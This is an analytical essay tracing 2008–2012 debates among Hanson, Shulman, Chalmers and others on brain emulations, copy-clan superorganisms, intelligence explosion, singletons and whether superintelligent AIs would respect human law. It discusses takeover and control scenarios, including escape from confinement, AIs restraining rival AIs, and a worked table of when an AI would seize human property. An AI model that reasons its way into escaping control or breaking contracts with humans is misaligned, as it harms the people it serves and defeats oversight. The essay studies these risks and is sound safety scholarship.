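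If sufficient computing power were the last requirement to be met, emulations of ever larger animals would come before human ones. A mouse has about 0.1 per cent as many synapses (connections between brain cells) as a human. If the computing required grows in proportion, a mouse emulation should be possible 11 to 19 years before a human one, and a macaque emulation three to five years before. But if the last requirement were scanning resolution, or an understanding of how to interpret the images or model the cells, powerful computers would already exist. A small project could then go from emulating simple animals to emulating people quickly enough to take everyone by surprise.

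Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely obstacles were computing power and the money to build large automated scanning facilities. This suggests a gradual arrival, with full human emulation before the middle of the century if a model of the cells' electrical activity is detailed enough. But projects might not get there together, because on the roadmap's figures a project with a billion dollars to spend on computers could run an emulation 11 to 19 years before one with a million. A rich government could therefore have emulations for a decade before most other organisations could afford one, even if everybody had expected them.

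They also pointed out that a firm would be unlikely to pay for the research unless it had a good chance of owning the results. Such a firm has good reason to keep its methods secret, but Hanson was relying on leaks to stop any one project from getting too far ahead.

### Whether the first project could stay ahead

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson described a fierce race in which different teams might be the first to emulate a brain, the first to sell emulations, and the first to make them really cheap. The leader could earn trillions, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But he couldn't see how anyone would get far enough ahead to take over without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

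Carl Shulman, later a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, disagreed. Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, considered the moment when running an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than hiring a human one. From then on the leading project needs no outside staff or partners, only computers. He described its progress with a simple equation:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the project's knowledge, measured in years of research already done, h is the amount of hardware it has, and e is the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as knowledge grows. A government could give the project much of the nation's computing capacity, increasing its staff from thousands to millions. Shulman concluded that enough hardware would lead to an intelligence explosion.

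The equation supports a weaker conclusion. Ten times as much hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner, but it doesn't change how strongly e responds to new knowledge, which determines whether progress speeds up or peters out. Still, a head start might be all the project needs. Research rarely divides perfectly among researchers, but if it did, a thousand times as many of them would do a year's work in less than nine hours, and rivals would have almost no time to copy the results.

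Hanson replied that a leader that uses its own emulations for research gives up the rent others would pay for them, and that rivals with money could invest in research too. This is a good answer if rivals can rent emulations as cheap as the leader's. In Shulman's scenario they can't, because only the leader knows how to make them.

Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about whether the copies would cooperate. Shulman thought a project could scan a few people who shared an ideology and use their copies to build a cartel of unprecedented size and unity. Hanson objected that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He expected firms to choose people to scan based on their sanity and earning power, and didn't think the copies would cooperate well enough to sustain a cartel.

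### Superorganisms

Shulman developed his side of this argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), a paper for the Singularity Institute. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. Superorganisms are copy clans (sets of copies or near-copies that share goals) whose members will accept deletion. Shulman thought this willingness would make such groups much more productive than workers who each wanted to survive.

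One gain comes from running each emulation only at its best. The group saves an emulation when it is rested and alert, starts a copy from that file for each short task, and deletes the copy afterwards. Suppose an ordinary emulation works ten of every 24 hours it runs, and gets 50% more done in its best hour than in an average working hour. Running only the best hour would give 3.6 times as much work from the same computers. Shulman expected a severalfold gain on any task that takes less than about an hour.

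The group could also experiment, for example by teaching a subject to a million copies in different ways, keeping the few that learned best as templates for the next generation, and deleting the others. It could test changes to the brain software in the same way, even though most would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill. These gains would build on one another, while starting every task with a fresh copy gives only a one-time boost. The gains would also be hard for outsiders to imitate if the best methods suited only one person's brain.

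According to Shulman, some people already hold views that would lead them to accept being deleted. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who believes this may not mind deletion if a copy from the night before carries on. Others might see deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to make them care about one another. If A makes copies B and C and cares about both equally, A will usually get more of what it wants if B and C also care about both equally.

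When wages barely cover the rent on a computer, a superorganism that gets slightly more work out of each machine can pay slightly more for it and outbid emulations with no other income. Competition could therefore make superorganisms most of the population even if they started as a small minority. They would also be better at profiting from their own improvements, because members with stable shared values would refrain from flooding the market with copies, even without patents or courts to stop them.

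A government could forbid all this, but it might need emulated police to enforce the ban. It would also face the problem Bostrom had raised in 2004, that less restrictive rivals would outgrow it. If economies doubled every few weeks, one permissive country could soon have most of the world's economic and military power, and other countries would have to drop their restrictions or risk conquest.

Shulman thought a country of superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. He imagined a first strike that would destroy the enemy completely but lead to retaliation that killed 90 per cent of the attackers. People who want to live would not attack, but a superorganism could use the spoils of war to build computers and replace its lost members from saved files as fast as it built them. This overstates how easily the superorganism could recover, since a strike that destroys the enemy completely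 leaves few spoils. Even so, a superorganism would have less to lose from retaliation than people who want to live.

### From many copies to one authority

The argument so far implies a world with several superorganisms, each with perhaps billions of members. Shulman then asked how a single authority, Bostrom's singleton, could arise from them. One country might get far enough ahead to disarm the rest. Its government could staff the army, police and civil service with copies of one trusted person, and replace each copy after a short period of work, before its views had time to change. It could even assign a copy to watch every resident. Shulman noted that such a force could protect a liberal democracy or keep a totalitarian state in power forever.

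The other route is a treaty. Arms treaties are hard to agree on because neither side trusts the other's inspectors with its secrets. Shulman proposed joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side, running inside a program that anyone could examine. Any member could report a violation, but the teams could send only short, public messages. They would regularly return to a saved state from before the inspection, so that they forgot whatever else they had seen. If this worked between two superorganisms, others could join until the arrangement covered the world.

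The superorganisms would have a strong motive to seek a treaty, because without one, competition might force each of them to adopt risky changes to its own minds, some of which could cause insanity or replace its values. Shulman concluded that emulation makes a singleton easier to form than people had supposed, which raises the risk of a singleton with bad values and lowers the risk from endless competition. He recommended choosing and testing the first emulations carefully, since their values might last.

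### What would pull copies apart

A superorganism has to start with someone who cares about the group, or about every copy equally. Two copies of a selfish person have identical values, but each wants to save itself, so they will fight when only one computer is left. The tests therefore have to distinguish someone who cares about the other copies from someone who only claims to. Shulman suggested staged situations and direct inspection of the emulation's software. Staged situations would be possible as soon as emulations worked, but inspection requires knowing what loyalty looks like in a brain, and emulation was attractive because it would not require understanding brains that well.

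Resetting copies to a saved state keeps them loyal by stopping them from learning. The lost learning hardly matters for a guard or an inspector, but a scientist reset every evening would never master a new field. Some copies would have to run for months or years, so the group would have to save and test new versions of them. These versions would become less alike as they specialised.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubted that copies of an emulated brain could easily share values. His main objection was that there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned into one mind, and that a single copy that is good at everything on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He also observed that values are more unified within one brain than within a family or a species, and within a team than within a nation. He thought copying might make the largest tightly knit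 groups somewhat larger, but saw no reason why they should grow to cover the whole world.

The objection is strongest for research and weakest for police work and inspection. This is a problem for Hanson's argument, because police work and inspection matter most for holding power. A government with perfectly loyal guards can stay in power even if its chemists are less loyal.

His other objection was that most of the gains don't require shared values. Before being copied, an emulation could agree to the terms of the copy's life, including that it would end when the copy could no longer cover its costs. Farmers have long risked starvation under ordinary property rights. The courts needed to stop clans from stealing from each other could also settle disputes within a clan.

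Shulman, in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, questioned in 2008 whether copies would keep such agreements. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, expert in one programming language and running in one company's data centre. A new language appears, copies of a programmer called Bob can do the work more cheaply, and the company prepares to shut down every Alice. The Alices have the numbers and skills to resist, and most other emulations might help them because they expect the same fate soon. If the Alices resist, human owners will probably lose their capital. If somebody can make them submit, by force or by shaping their motives, anyone who wants to rule the world could use the same methods to produce an obedient population.

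Hanson answered that people would need much less selection to accept a bargain peacefully than to become devoted to a superorganism. That seems right, but obedience to contracts spreads power only if many different parties hold the contracts. If millions of Alices work for thousands of firms and accept their end peacefully when their money runs out, those firms remain as independent as before. But a government that owns most of the computers can make the same bargain with all the Alices without needing their devotion.

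## 2010: Chalmers on the first advanced AI and the others around it

Shulman commented on *The Singularity*, in which Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument as numbered premises. Chalmers used "AI+" for AI more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He concluded that there will be AI++ within centuries, unless disaster, reluctance or deliberate prevention stops intelligent systems from building better ones. Thorstad has since argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this conclusion relies on assumptions about growth that have too little support.

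The conclusion would be equally true of one AI++ or a billion, and Chalmers was not trying to find out how many there would be. His vocabulary also made the question easy to overlook. He explains in a footnote that he uses "AI" both for individual systems, as in "an AI exists", and as a mass term, as in "AI exists". "There will be AI+" therefore means something like "there will be water", which doesn't specify how many systems there will be. Leaving the number open doesn't affect the proof, but it matters in the second half of the article, where Chalmers gives safety advice, because good advice depends on how many systems there are and how many people are building them.

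### One line of descent

Chalmers introduces the intelligence explosion in the plural, with each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines. His formal argument, however, follows a single line of descent. AI₀ creates AI₁, the first AI+, which creates AI₂, and so on until a system in the series counts as AI++. The crucial assumption, which he calls a proportionality thesis, is that a more intelligent system is proportionally better at designing intelligent systems.

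A second version of the proof replaces intelligence with any ability that can be used to produce more of itself. It includes the instruction "Let AI₀ be us", but "us" is many people. If ten thousand researchers built the first AI+, it might be cleverer than each of them but worse at designing AIs than all of them together. If it could do the work of ten good researchers, matching the community that built it would take a thousand copies. The copies would probably be cheap to make, so the intelligence explosion could still happen, but a population of AIs would take the second step. Chalmers could instead require AI₁ to outdo the whole community by itself, but it would then have to be much more capable than a machine slightly cleverer than the cleverest human.

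Hanson seems to have had a similar worry. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two special issues to replies to Chalmers's article, and Awret (2012) reports in *Introduction* Hanson's view that the abilities worth measuring are collective, not those of individual brains or machines.

### Why it matters which AI+ comes first

Chalmers addressed the number of AIs most directly when discussing what might prevent an intelligence explosion. He thought the most likely obstacle was motivation. People might decide not to build AI+, or might forbid it. AI+ systems might not want to create successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they realised that successors would be against their own interests. Someone who expects an explosion could reply that it takes only one AI+ with a strong wish to create greater systems. Chalmers agreed that this might well be right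 if that system were the first AI+, but a later one "may be subject to controls from other AI+", and the path to AI++ might be blocked.

The order matters because only humans could try to stop the first AI+, while any later one would also have to overcome machines as intelligent as itself. Those machines might have good reason to interfere, since an AI++ could do to them whatever it could do to people.

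Strictly, though, coming first is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI+ to go ahead freely. It must arrive before any AI+ that is willing and able to stop it, and it needs enough time to build a successor before such a rival appears. Even a tenth AI+ could go ahead if the other nine didn't care, didn't notice, or had no means of acting outside their own laboratories.

An example from Chalmers's introduction gives an idea of how much time that might be. He supposes that a machine needs two years of its own time to produce another that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The first successor takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the infinite series would be over within four years if physics allowed it. If a second project reached AI+ six months after the first and progressed in the same way, the leader would finish overwhelmingly ahead. When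 the leader's series ended, the follower would have completed only three generations, and its newest machine would be about a third more intelligent than the one it started with.

But this holds only if nobody interferes. The rival appears six months after the leader, and the leader's first successor takes two years to arrive. For the eighteen months in between, the two AI+ systems are equal in intelligence and speed, so either has ample time to obstruct the other or warn a government. If the machines never get any faster, the lead makes almost no difference. At 10 per cent a generation, a hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 49 generations, or 98 years, and six months is a quarter of one generation.

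Chalmers committed only to "within decades" for the step from AI+ to AI++, although he thought "within years" reasonable. If it took decades, other projects would almost certainly build AI+ in the meantime, and the first AI+ would have to deal with them. So the claim that the first AI+ might make an explosion inevitable holds only if takeoff is much faster than his main argument needs, the first AI+ has a long lead, or it can hide its work. He knew he had not settled this, and wrote that the answers depended on the motives and abilities of future systems, which are difficult to predict.

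Chalmers also didn't discuss how the other AI+ systems would keep control. A single failure would be enough to allow an AI++ to emerge, so the systems would need to watch every project in the world and agree on when to act. A group that could do this reliably would be close to a singleton.

### Populations of researchers and copies

Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion and pointed out that either could happen without the other. He mentioned a population explosion only in the footnote on Solomonoff.

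Solomonoff had more to say about it. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a machine about as good as a human at solving problems in fields such as mathematics and computer science. Training the first would be very expensive, but its owners could copy the contents of its memory into the next one quickly and cheaply. As the price of hardware was halving about every four years, he thought it should take little more than ten years to build ten thousand duplicates, which would come close to matching the whole community of computer scientists. He described what would happen next with two equations:

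dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, x is the amount of computing a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Both c and x start at 1. The constant A is set so that a community of size 1 halves the cost of computing every four years. More researchers make computing cheaper, so the same spending adds more researchers. For any positive R, c reaches infinity in a finite time. If R is 0.1, which means spending enough each year to enlarge the original community by a tenth at the original prices, this takes about 11 years.

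Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop being valid, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely. No single machine has to be more intelligent than a person for the equations to apply, but research does have to speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, which is a generous assumption if many of them are working on the same problems.

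They also leave open whether the capacity belongs to one machine or ten thousand. In an afterthought that Chalmers's footnote omits, Solomonoff favoured one. Two scientists who work more or less independently get about twice as much done as one, but he expected a machine with twice the capacity to do much more than that, because all its parts could share their knowledge in full detail. He thought it better to have two experts "in the same head" than in the same room. If he was right, an owner who joined machines would get more research out of them than many separate owners with the same total capacity, and a growing population of machines would tend to merge into a few very large systems.

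Chalmers also discussed brain emulations. He did not think that emulation alone could lead to AI+, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. But he suggested that emulations running on fast hardware or in large clusters might create AI+ much sooner than people could. In that case, many fast emulations might already exist when the first AI+ arrived. They would be much better placed to keep watch on it than humans thinking at ordinary speed, though they would not be among the "other AI+" that he expected to exercise control.

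Chalmers expected emulations to share the basic values of the people they came from and to differ in less basic ones. For instance, the emulation of a person who values self-preservation might come to care more about emulations than about other people. He thought these differences would grow if designers made several emulations of one person or adjusted an emulation's values afterwards. Shulman, also writing in 2010, relied on resetting copies to a saved state to prevent such drift.

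Later, while discussing personal identity, Chalmers imagines uploading Dave without destroying his brain, which leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Chalmers finds it natural to say that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends, and that DigiDave has some rights, but not to these. He does not say what happens when there are a thousand DigiDaves, none with a better claim than the rest. They would all start with Dave's memories but without his property, so they would have the same grievance as the copies of Hanson's lawyer.

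### Whose values decide

Chalmers wrote that in a world with AI++, what happens may largely depend on "what an AI++ values". If so, people should give the first systems good values and hope that each generation passes them on. He warned that this could fail, for example if a crisis forced an AI to create a powerful successor before it had time to get the successor's values right. Competition between AIs is an obvious source of such crises, though he doesn't mention it there.

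That claim depends heavily on considering only one AI++ system. If there are five with different values, the outcome also depends on how strong each one is, what they can trade, and whether they fight, so nobody could predict it from one system's values alone. A system that cared about humans could perhaps protect them against four that didn't, or it might have to give them up in a bargain.

Chalmers went further a few pages later. If there is ever a powerful AI+ or AI++ with the wrong values, he wrote, we can expect disaster. He didn't mean only values such as hatred of humans. A system that cared about scientific progress and was indifferent to people would be enough, since in the long run it would have no reason to leave room for them. (A footnote briefly rejects Hanson's view that it matters more for AIs to obey the law.)

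This is hard to reconcile with the passage on control. If other AI+ systems can stop one AI+ from building an AI++, they can presumably stop it from doing other kinds of damage, so a single badly designed AI+ need not be a disaster. The two statements are consistent if "powerful" means more powerful than everything that might oppose the system. On that reading, the warning applies to a world of many AIs only after one of them has become that powerful.

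In discussing the place of humans, Chalmers was clearly picturing many superintelligences. He listed four possibilities: extinction, isolation from the AIs, life among them as inferiors, and integration. He preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent through brain enhancement, or through uploading followed by enhancement. If millions of people did this, there would be millions of AI++ systems, each with the values of a different person. He wanted people to live as the peers of the AIs. If one AI++ decided everything, that would be possible only if it chose to leave people free and equal, as Yudkowsky's Sysop was supposed to.

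### Safety rules when there are many builders

Chalmers summarised his advice as seven maxims in a footnote. They are easiest to follow if a single organisation is building advanced AI and can take its time. For each maxim, the table gives the likely result if one project follows it and others do not.

| Maxim | If other projects ignore it |
|---|---|
| Build human-based AI first, if possible | Another design may reach AI+ first |
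| If not, give AIs human-friendly values | Some AIs will have other values |
| Make early AIs averse to creating successors | Someone else's AI starts the explosion |
| Go slow | The careful project falls behind |
| Create AI in virtual worlds | Other AIs begin with access to the real one |
| No "red pills", meaning ways out of the virtual world | Other AIs can get out |
| Minimise the information that reaches the AI | Other AIs learn how to influence people |

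The maxim on friendly values is the strongest. If AI+ systems can control one another, every friendly one helps, even when some are hostile. The maxims on slowness and successors are much weaker because they are what Yudkowsky called unanimous strategies, which work only if every project complies. If each of ten projects independently has a 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is about 35 per cent. These two maxims can even work against the first, since a friendly AI+ that will not create a successor is poorly placed to restrain a rival's AI+ that will.

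The third maxim is also ambiguous. Chalmers suggested that the first systems should assign a strong negative value to the creation of further systems, so that people could study them before deciding whether to continue. An AI that objects only to creating successors itself will do nothing while others overtake it. If it objects to anyone creating them, it has a motive to interfere with every other AI project in the world, even though its builders meant to make a cautious research subject.

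The three maxims on confinement protect people only from the confined AI. Chalmers also admitted that a virtual world would limit the speed and capacity of the systems in it, and that many of the benefits of AI+ might come from giving it access to the real world. A company or an army that skipped confinement would therefore get more out of its AI, and sooner.

Chalmers wrote that financial, intellectual or military competition might lead developers to ignore such constraints, and that he would largely set aside the practical question of how to impose them. It makes sense to ask whether a rule would help before asking how to enforce it. His extreme case was a "singularity bomb", an AI+ whose first aim is to destroy the planet, or some population, and whose second is to create ever more intelligent systems with the same aims until it succeeds. A single responsible developer would never build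 one, but with enough developers somebody might, and other AI+ systems would then need to stop it.

Another footnote describes how rivalry between countries could prevent a ban. When Chalmers discussed these ideas with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, somebody asked whether the United States might try to prevent AI+ because of the risk of an explosion. The consensus was that it would not, since trying to prevent AI+ would only make a foreign power more likely to create it first. Chalmers added that, on this reasoning, AI+ would be risky for the American government, but Chinese AI+ would be far riskier.

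The comparison makes sense if an AI+ will serve the country that builds it, but the country of origin matters much less if the main danger is an AI that nobody controls. A race would also tend to produce several AI+ systems within a short time of each other. By Chalmers's reasoning, this would make it easier for them to hold one another back. Each would also be more likely to have been built in a hurry.

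### The 2012 reply

Chalmers returned to populations in 2012, in his reply to the symposium's 26 contributions. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had doubted that AI++ was possible, because each improvement might be smaller than the last. Chalmers answered that even if human minds are already near the limits of clever design, an explosion in speed and population alone might produce something very close to AI++. He imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years with hundreds of geniuses. He argued that it would be as far above us as we are above dogs, perhaps even mice, and further still if the geniuses were replaced by hundreds of AI+ systems.

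Five years is about 158 million seconds, so to finish the work in one second, hundreds of minds would have to think 158 million times as fast as people. At the factor of a million that Yudkowsky thought physically possible, it would take them a little over two and a half minutes, which hardly weakens the example. A more serious problem is that much of the Manhattan Project consisted of building factories and reactors, and physical processes such as the setting of concrete take the same time however fast the minds think.

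The step from hundreds of geniuses to "a being" matters for the question of whether there would be one dominant AI or many. The people on the Manhattan Project worked for one government, towards one goal, under one command. If the same people had worked in twenty competing firms, they might have invented just as much, but they would not have added up to a single being. Population growth can therefore give the world the abilities of an AI++ without giving them to any single being. Chalmers needed to show only that such abilities were possible, since that was the doubt he was answering.

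His other remark was a reply to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who held that people should never release a confined AI, even one they had reason to think benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed. He wrote that someone will probably produce an unconfined AI+ anyway as technology progresses, and that it is presumably better if the first one is benign. He raised a related objection to Ben Goertzel's proposal for a guardian AI, fearing that a more advanced ordinary AI would make the guardian obsolete before it was finished.

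The remark about release starts from the premise that nobody can keep the many developers in check for ever, but it ends with advice about a single system. This is reasonable if the first unconfined AI+ can limit the danger from later ones, such as by helping people defend themselves or by preventing those systems from building an AI++. If it can't, a benign first AI+ helps only until the second one gets out.

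## 2009 to 2012: Hanson and Chalmers on law, values and conflict between generations

Chalmers expected disaster if a powerful AI ever had the wrong values. Hanson thought this worry was mostly misplaced, because people can live well among others whose values they dislike, as long as everyone obeys the same laws. They argued about this between 2009 and 2012, mostly in passing. Hanson wrote two blog posts and a short journal article, and Chalmers wrote a footnote and a few paragraphs. Neither asked how many AIs there would have to be for Hanson's argument to work. The number matters because laws and contracts are arrangements among parties who want something from one another, and an AI without equals might want nothing from anybody.

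### A country to retire in

In 2009 Hanson asked the undergraduates in his law and economics class what sort of robots they wanted in the future. Most wanted robots that would stay inferior to them: stupid, short-lived, easy to kill and without values of their own. When he asked what should happen if he became a robot, they said he should lose all his human privileges. Most of the about two dozen experts at a workshop around the same time would accept robots with vast abilities, but thought it very important that the robots have the right values.

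Hanson wrote on his blog that both groups had missed the main point. He argued that someone who had to emigrate would look for friends, cheap goods, demand for their skills and protection from robbery and violence. They would hardly choose a country because its people were short and sickly, or because of how those people answered the World Values Survey. Someone choosing a country to retire in would care less about demand for their skills and just as much about the rest.

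Hanson used the emigrant as a model for the period when robots are not vastly more capable than people, and the retired person as a model for the period after that. In the later period people would have little work to sell and would live off what they owned, so they would need robots to respect property. Hanson thought that if robots settled disputes with people under the same law that kept the peace among themselves, people could live comfortably for a very long time in a world that robots ran. Values would still matter a little, because a hiker who likes empty trails would be worse off if robots also enjoyed hiking.

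The argument depends mostly on the condition about using the same law, which assumes that there are many robots that need to keep the peace with one another. Hanson took that for granted, as he had in 2008. One of his readers did not, and commented that fair markets have existed only where something stopped the powerful from cheating. The reader thought this would not happen under a singleton but might if AIs were plentiful and competed with one another.

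Another blogger defended Hanson on different grounds, arguing that outsiders can check whether someone obeys a law much more easily than they can check someone's values. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but nobody can work out whether its policy on toilet breaks was the best possible by the standard of everything people care about. Similarly, a programmer might give an AI all of human values, but everyone else would have to take the programmer's word for it. The blogger accepted that values might matter most if the first AI were so powerful that only its programmer had any influence. This explains the disagreement better than Hanson's own post does, because Yudkowsky was advising whoever builds the first powerful AI and Hanson was advising everyone else.

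### Ants and foreigners

Chalmers replied in footnote 19 of his 2010 article that if an AI is much more powerful than people and has sufficiently different values, it will have little incentive to obey human laws. He added that its own laws may protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

Ants can't own things, sue anyone or keep an agreement. Hanson had said something similar about wild animals, which he thought people don't really like because the animals break the peace and are hard to deal with. Humans could at least make and keep agreements, and they would start out owning nearly everything, though it is not obvious that this would help them against an AI++.

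In April 2010 Hanson responded to the article, but not to the footnote, in a post called *Seek Peace, Not Values*. He accused Chalmers of "an unhealthy obsession with foreigner values" and listed three ordinary reasons for fearing foreigners. He claimed that Chalmers had offered no reasons for fearing robots beyond these three.

One is the fear of strangers. Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, so killing an unexpected stranger was probably the safest policy. Trade, contracts, law and treaties have since made it possible to live with people who look, talk and act differently. Each side needs to be able to translate the other's language and have some idea of how the other will behave, but they don't need to share the same values.

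People may also fear that richer newcomers will outbid them. This gets worse as the newcomers' tastes become more like their own, since two groups that both love sea views will compete for the same houses. Hanson's other example was the arrival of cars, which lowered the wages of people who worked with horses. He added in brackets that the horses did far worse, because most could no longer earn their keep. A horse had only its labour to sell, and once that was worth less than its hay, its owner had no reason to feed it. Hanson answered that humans can save. Wages are far above subsistence and interest rates have long been high, so modest savings could support many descendants, provided that property stays secure.

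Hanson's argument therefore depends on the remaining fear, war and theft. He pointed out that nations have become better at preventing both by making commitments and watching each other's important actions, with little help from sympathy. In his view, the chance that foreigners will steal from us one day is no reason to exterminate them now. He wanted people to treat robots the same way, with caution and an expectation of gains from trade, until someone gave a credible reason to fear robots more than other foreigners.

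Chalmers had given such a reason in footnote 19. Countries that keep the peace can usually hurt each other, or have allies who can, while Chalmers was worried about a party too strong for anyone to hurt. Hanson quoted the passage the footnote is attached to but didn't mention the footnote.

He returned to the post on 6 April because readers seemed to think he had called robots harmless or their values irrelevant. He had meant that the obsession with values distracts people from better precautions. As precautions, he now recommended that humans and robots live mixed together, so that many natural alliances include members of both groups, and that they use the same institutions, or at least similar ones, to keep the peace within and between the groups.

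### Superintelligence as the next generation

Hanson (2012) compared superintelligent machines to children instead of foreigners in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, his article in the symposium on Chalmers's paper. He used "descendants" loosely for anything that originates from us and echoes us in its form and details, including superintelligent machines. He argued that Chalmers's two main fears were the fears that older generations have always had about younger ones.

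The first concern is that the young will treat the old badly. Overlapping generations compete for resources, and the old have less bargaining power because their abilities decline and each new generation tends to be more capable than the last. At the extreme, the young might kill the old. In market economies, people deal with this by saving money in their most capable years and living on it later. Strangers usually honour this arrangement, although crime, fraud, taxation and hyperinflation reduce those savings. Hanson was unsympathetic to Chalmers's wish that people should become superintelligent themselves. He compared it to an older generation that cannot bear a retirement home, or life among more capable young people, and insists on always being the most capable generation.

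The second fear is that the young will have different values. The old have always wanted their descendants to stay loyal to a clan, a religion or a set of customs, and most of our ancestors from a few centuries ago would dislike what we have become. Indoctrination wears off quickly, so Hanson suggested paying descendants to stay loyal, through bequests with conditions attached. A thousand dollars invested at 5 per cent grows to about 17 million in two hundred years, so the dead could in principle offer a great deal.

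Hanson's remedy for both problems was strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. If courts enforced them simply and consistently for everyone, the practice would become so well established that later generations would hesitate to break it, for fear that other contracts would fail too. He accepted that this would not work in every scenario, but thought it far easier and safer than trying to prove that an AI and all its successors would keep certain values forever, which would require very strict control over everyone who might build one.

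Hanson also claimed "many successful historical analogies" for the proposal. That is fair for pensions but not for bequests that pay people to keep the old loyalties. He wrote that the law enforces few such terms, because people dislike letting "dead hands" control the living. Half of the proposal would therefore require courts to begin enforcing terms they have mostly refused to enforce, and to make this an unbreakable habit before superintelligence arrives.

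The speed of growth is a further difficulty. The world economy now doubles about twice during a 30-year retirement. In a growth era like the one Hanson expected, with a doubling every three months, it would double 120 times, as many as in 1,800 years at today's rate. Pension law would have to last through all the changes that came with such growth. Savings that kept up with the economy would grow a thousandfold in two and a half years, so retired people could pay generously for protection, though they would still have to trust whoever they paid.

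Property law also protects only what somebody owns. When Hanson reprinted the proposal in *Chalmers Reply #2*, a blog post announcing the article, one of his readers imagined a case in which humans lose free oxygen although no one breaks a contract or steals anything. In a world with ten billion humans and 100 trillion AIs, the AIs vote to remove oxygen from the air because it rusts metal and feeds fires. They subsidise everyone then alive who needs to breathe, but anyone born later has to buy oxygen at the market price.

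Hanson overlooked perhaps the best argument for his proposal. Young people put up with pensions partly because they expect to be old one day, and AIs could have the same reason. If better models arrive every few months, each AI soon belongs to an older generation and has savings for the courts to protect. This argument works only if old AIs still exist after new ones replace them, so it doesn't apply to a single AI that keeps improving itself and never becomes part of an older generation.

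### Chalmers's two objections

In his 2012 reply to the symposium, Chalmers first answered Hanson's complaint that the 2010 article's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since ordinary growth would lead to superintelligence anyway. Hanson had mentioned the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores of about three points a decade. Chalmers calculated that three centuries of this would add 90 points, which might reach AI+ levels of intelligence but nowhere near AI++. He thought economic and cultural growth more powerful, but said Hanson had given no argument that it could speed up enough. That isn't quite right, because Hanson had repeated his argument from past growth eras, though a jump to a new era is hardly the "simple continuation" of a trend that Hanson called it.

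Chalmers saw two problems with the proposal itself, both due to the difference in power. AI+ systems may gain more by ignoring humans than humans can offer them, and may have little incentive to respect the human legal system at all. How serious either problem is depends on the systems' values, so people who rely on contracts still have to get those values into an acceptable range. Chalmers added that even similar values might not be enough, as encounters between indigenous and invading human societies tend to show.

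The first problem is largely a consequence of the second. Humans would have plenty to offer when AI+ arrived, since they would own land, mines, power stations and computers, but they could sell these only to a buyer who would not simply take them. So the question is mostly why a much stronger party would respect a weaker party's property.

Chalmers's historical example damages Hanson's argument more than its brief mention suggests. The argument depends on AIs fearing that breaking one kind of promise will endanger the others. For generations, settlers in North America broke treaties with the peoples whose land they wanted while still enforcing contracts among themselves, and their own commerce did not break down.

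Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute objected in footnote 23 of their survey chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They quoted Hanson's complaint that Chalmers had not said why these conflicts differ in any interesting way from earlier ones, and replied that this conflict could end the human species, not just some group of people. (Hanson also made the generational argument against their chapter, in a 2012 comment.) The winners of an ordinary conflict between generations are human, and they have children. Hanson could say that machines would carry on as our descendants, but people who wanted human descendants would still not have them. Extinction also weakens contracts, because the victim of a broken promise, or the victim's family, can usually go to court, and after extinction neither would be left to do so.

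### When a system would keep its contracts

Some invented numbers make Hanson's unravelling argument easier to test. Suppose an AI could seize the property of the humans it has contracts with. It gains G by doing so, but there is a probability p that the seizure unravels contract law in general, which is worth V to the AI. If nothing else influences it, it keeps its contracts when

G < p × V

| Illustration | G | p | V | Expected loss (p × V) | Result |
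|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many AIs, one law for everyone | 1 | 5% | 100 | 5 | Keeps its contracts |
| No other AI of similar power | 1 | 5% | 2 | 0.1 | Seizes |
| Many AIs that agree to exempt humans | 1 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | Seizes |

In the first case, the system could gain 1 but expects to lose 5, so it behaves well whatever it thinks of people. In the second, the singleton case, contract law is worth little to the system because only humans are left to make contracts with, so Hanson's argument gives them no protection. Hanson expected growth to be global and therefore thought a singleton unlikely, so he could accept this without changing his mind.

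The third case is the dangerous one for Hanson's argument. It has many AIs, which all value the law and trade with one another every day, but they have agreed that robbing a human doesn't count against the robber. They therefore learn nothing from such a robbery about how the robber will treat other AIs. So having many AIs is necessary for his argument but not sufficient.

Hanson's 1994 remark about why short people don't kill tall people suggests an answer. An agreement to exempt one group from the law's protection is unstable if nobody can be sure where the exemptions will stop. But the line between humans and AIs is very clear, so an AI that helps to rob humans need not fear that other AIs will later mistake it for a human.

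This makes the two precautions of April 2010 more important than they looked. If human savings are in companies that AIs also own, and human contracts go through the same courts in the same form, nobody can deny humans the protection of the law without hurting many AIs. Mixing and common institutions would keep p at 5 per cent, but they have to be in place while humans still have a say in how the institutions work.

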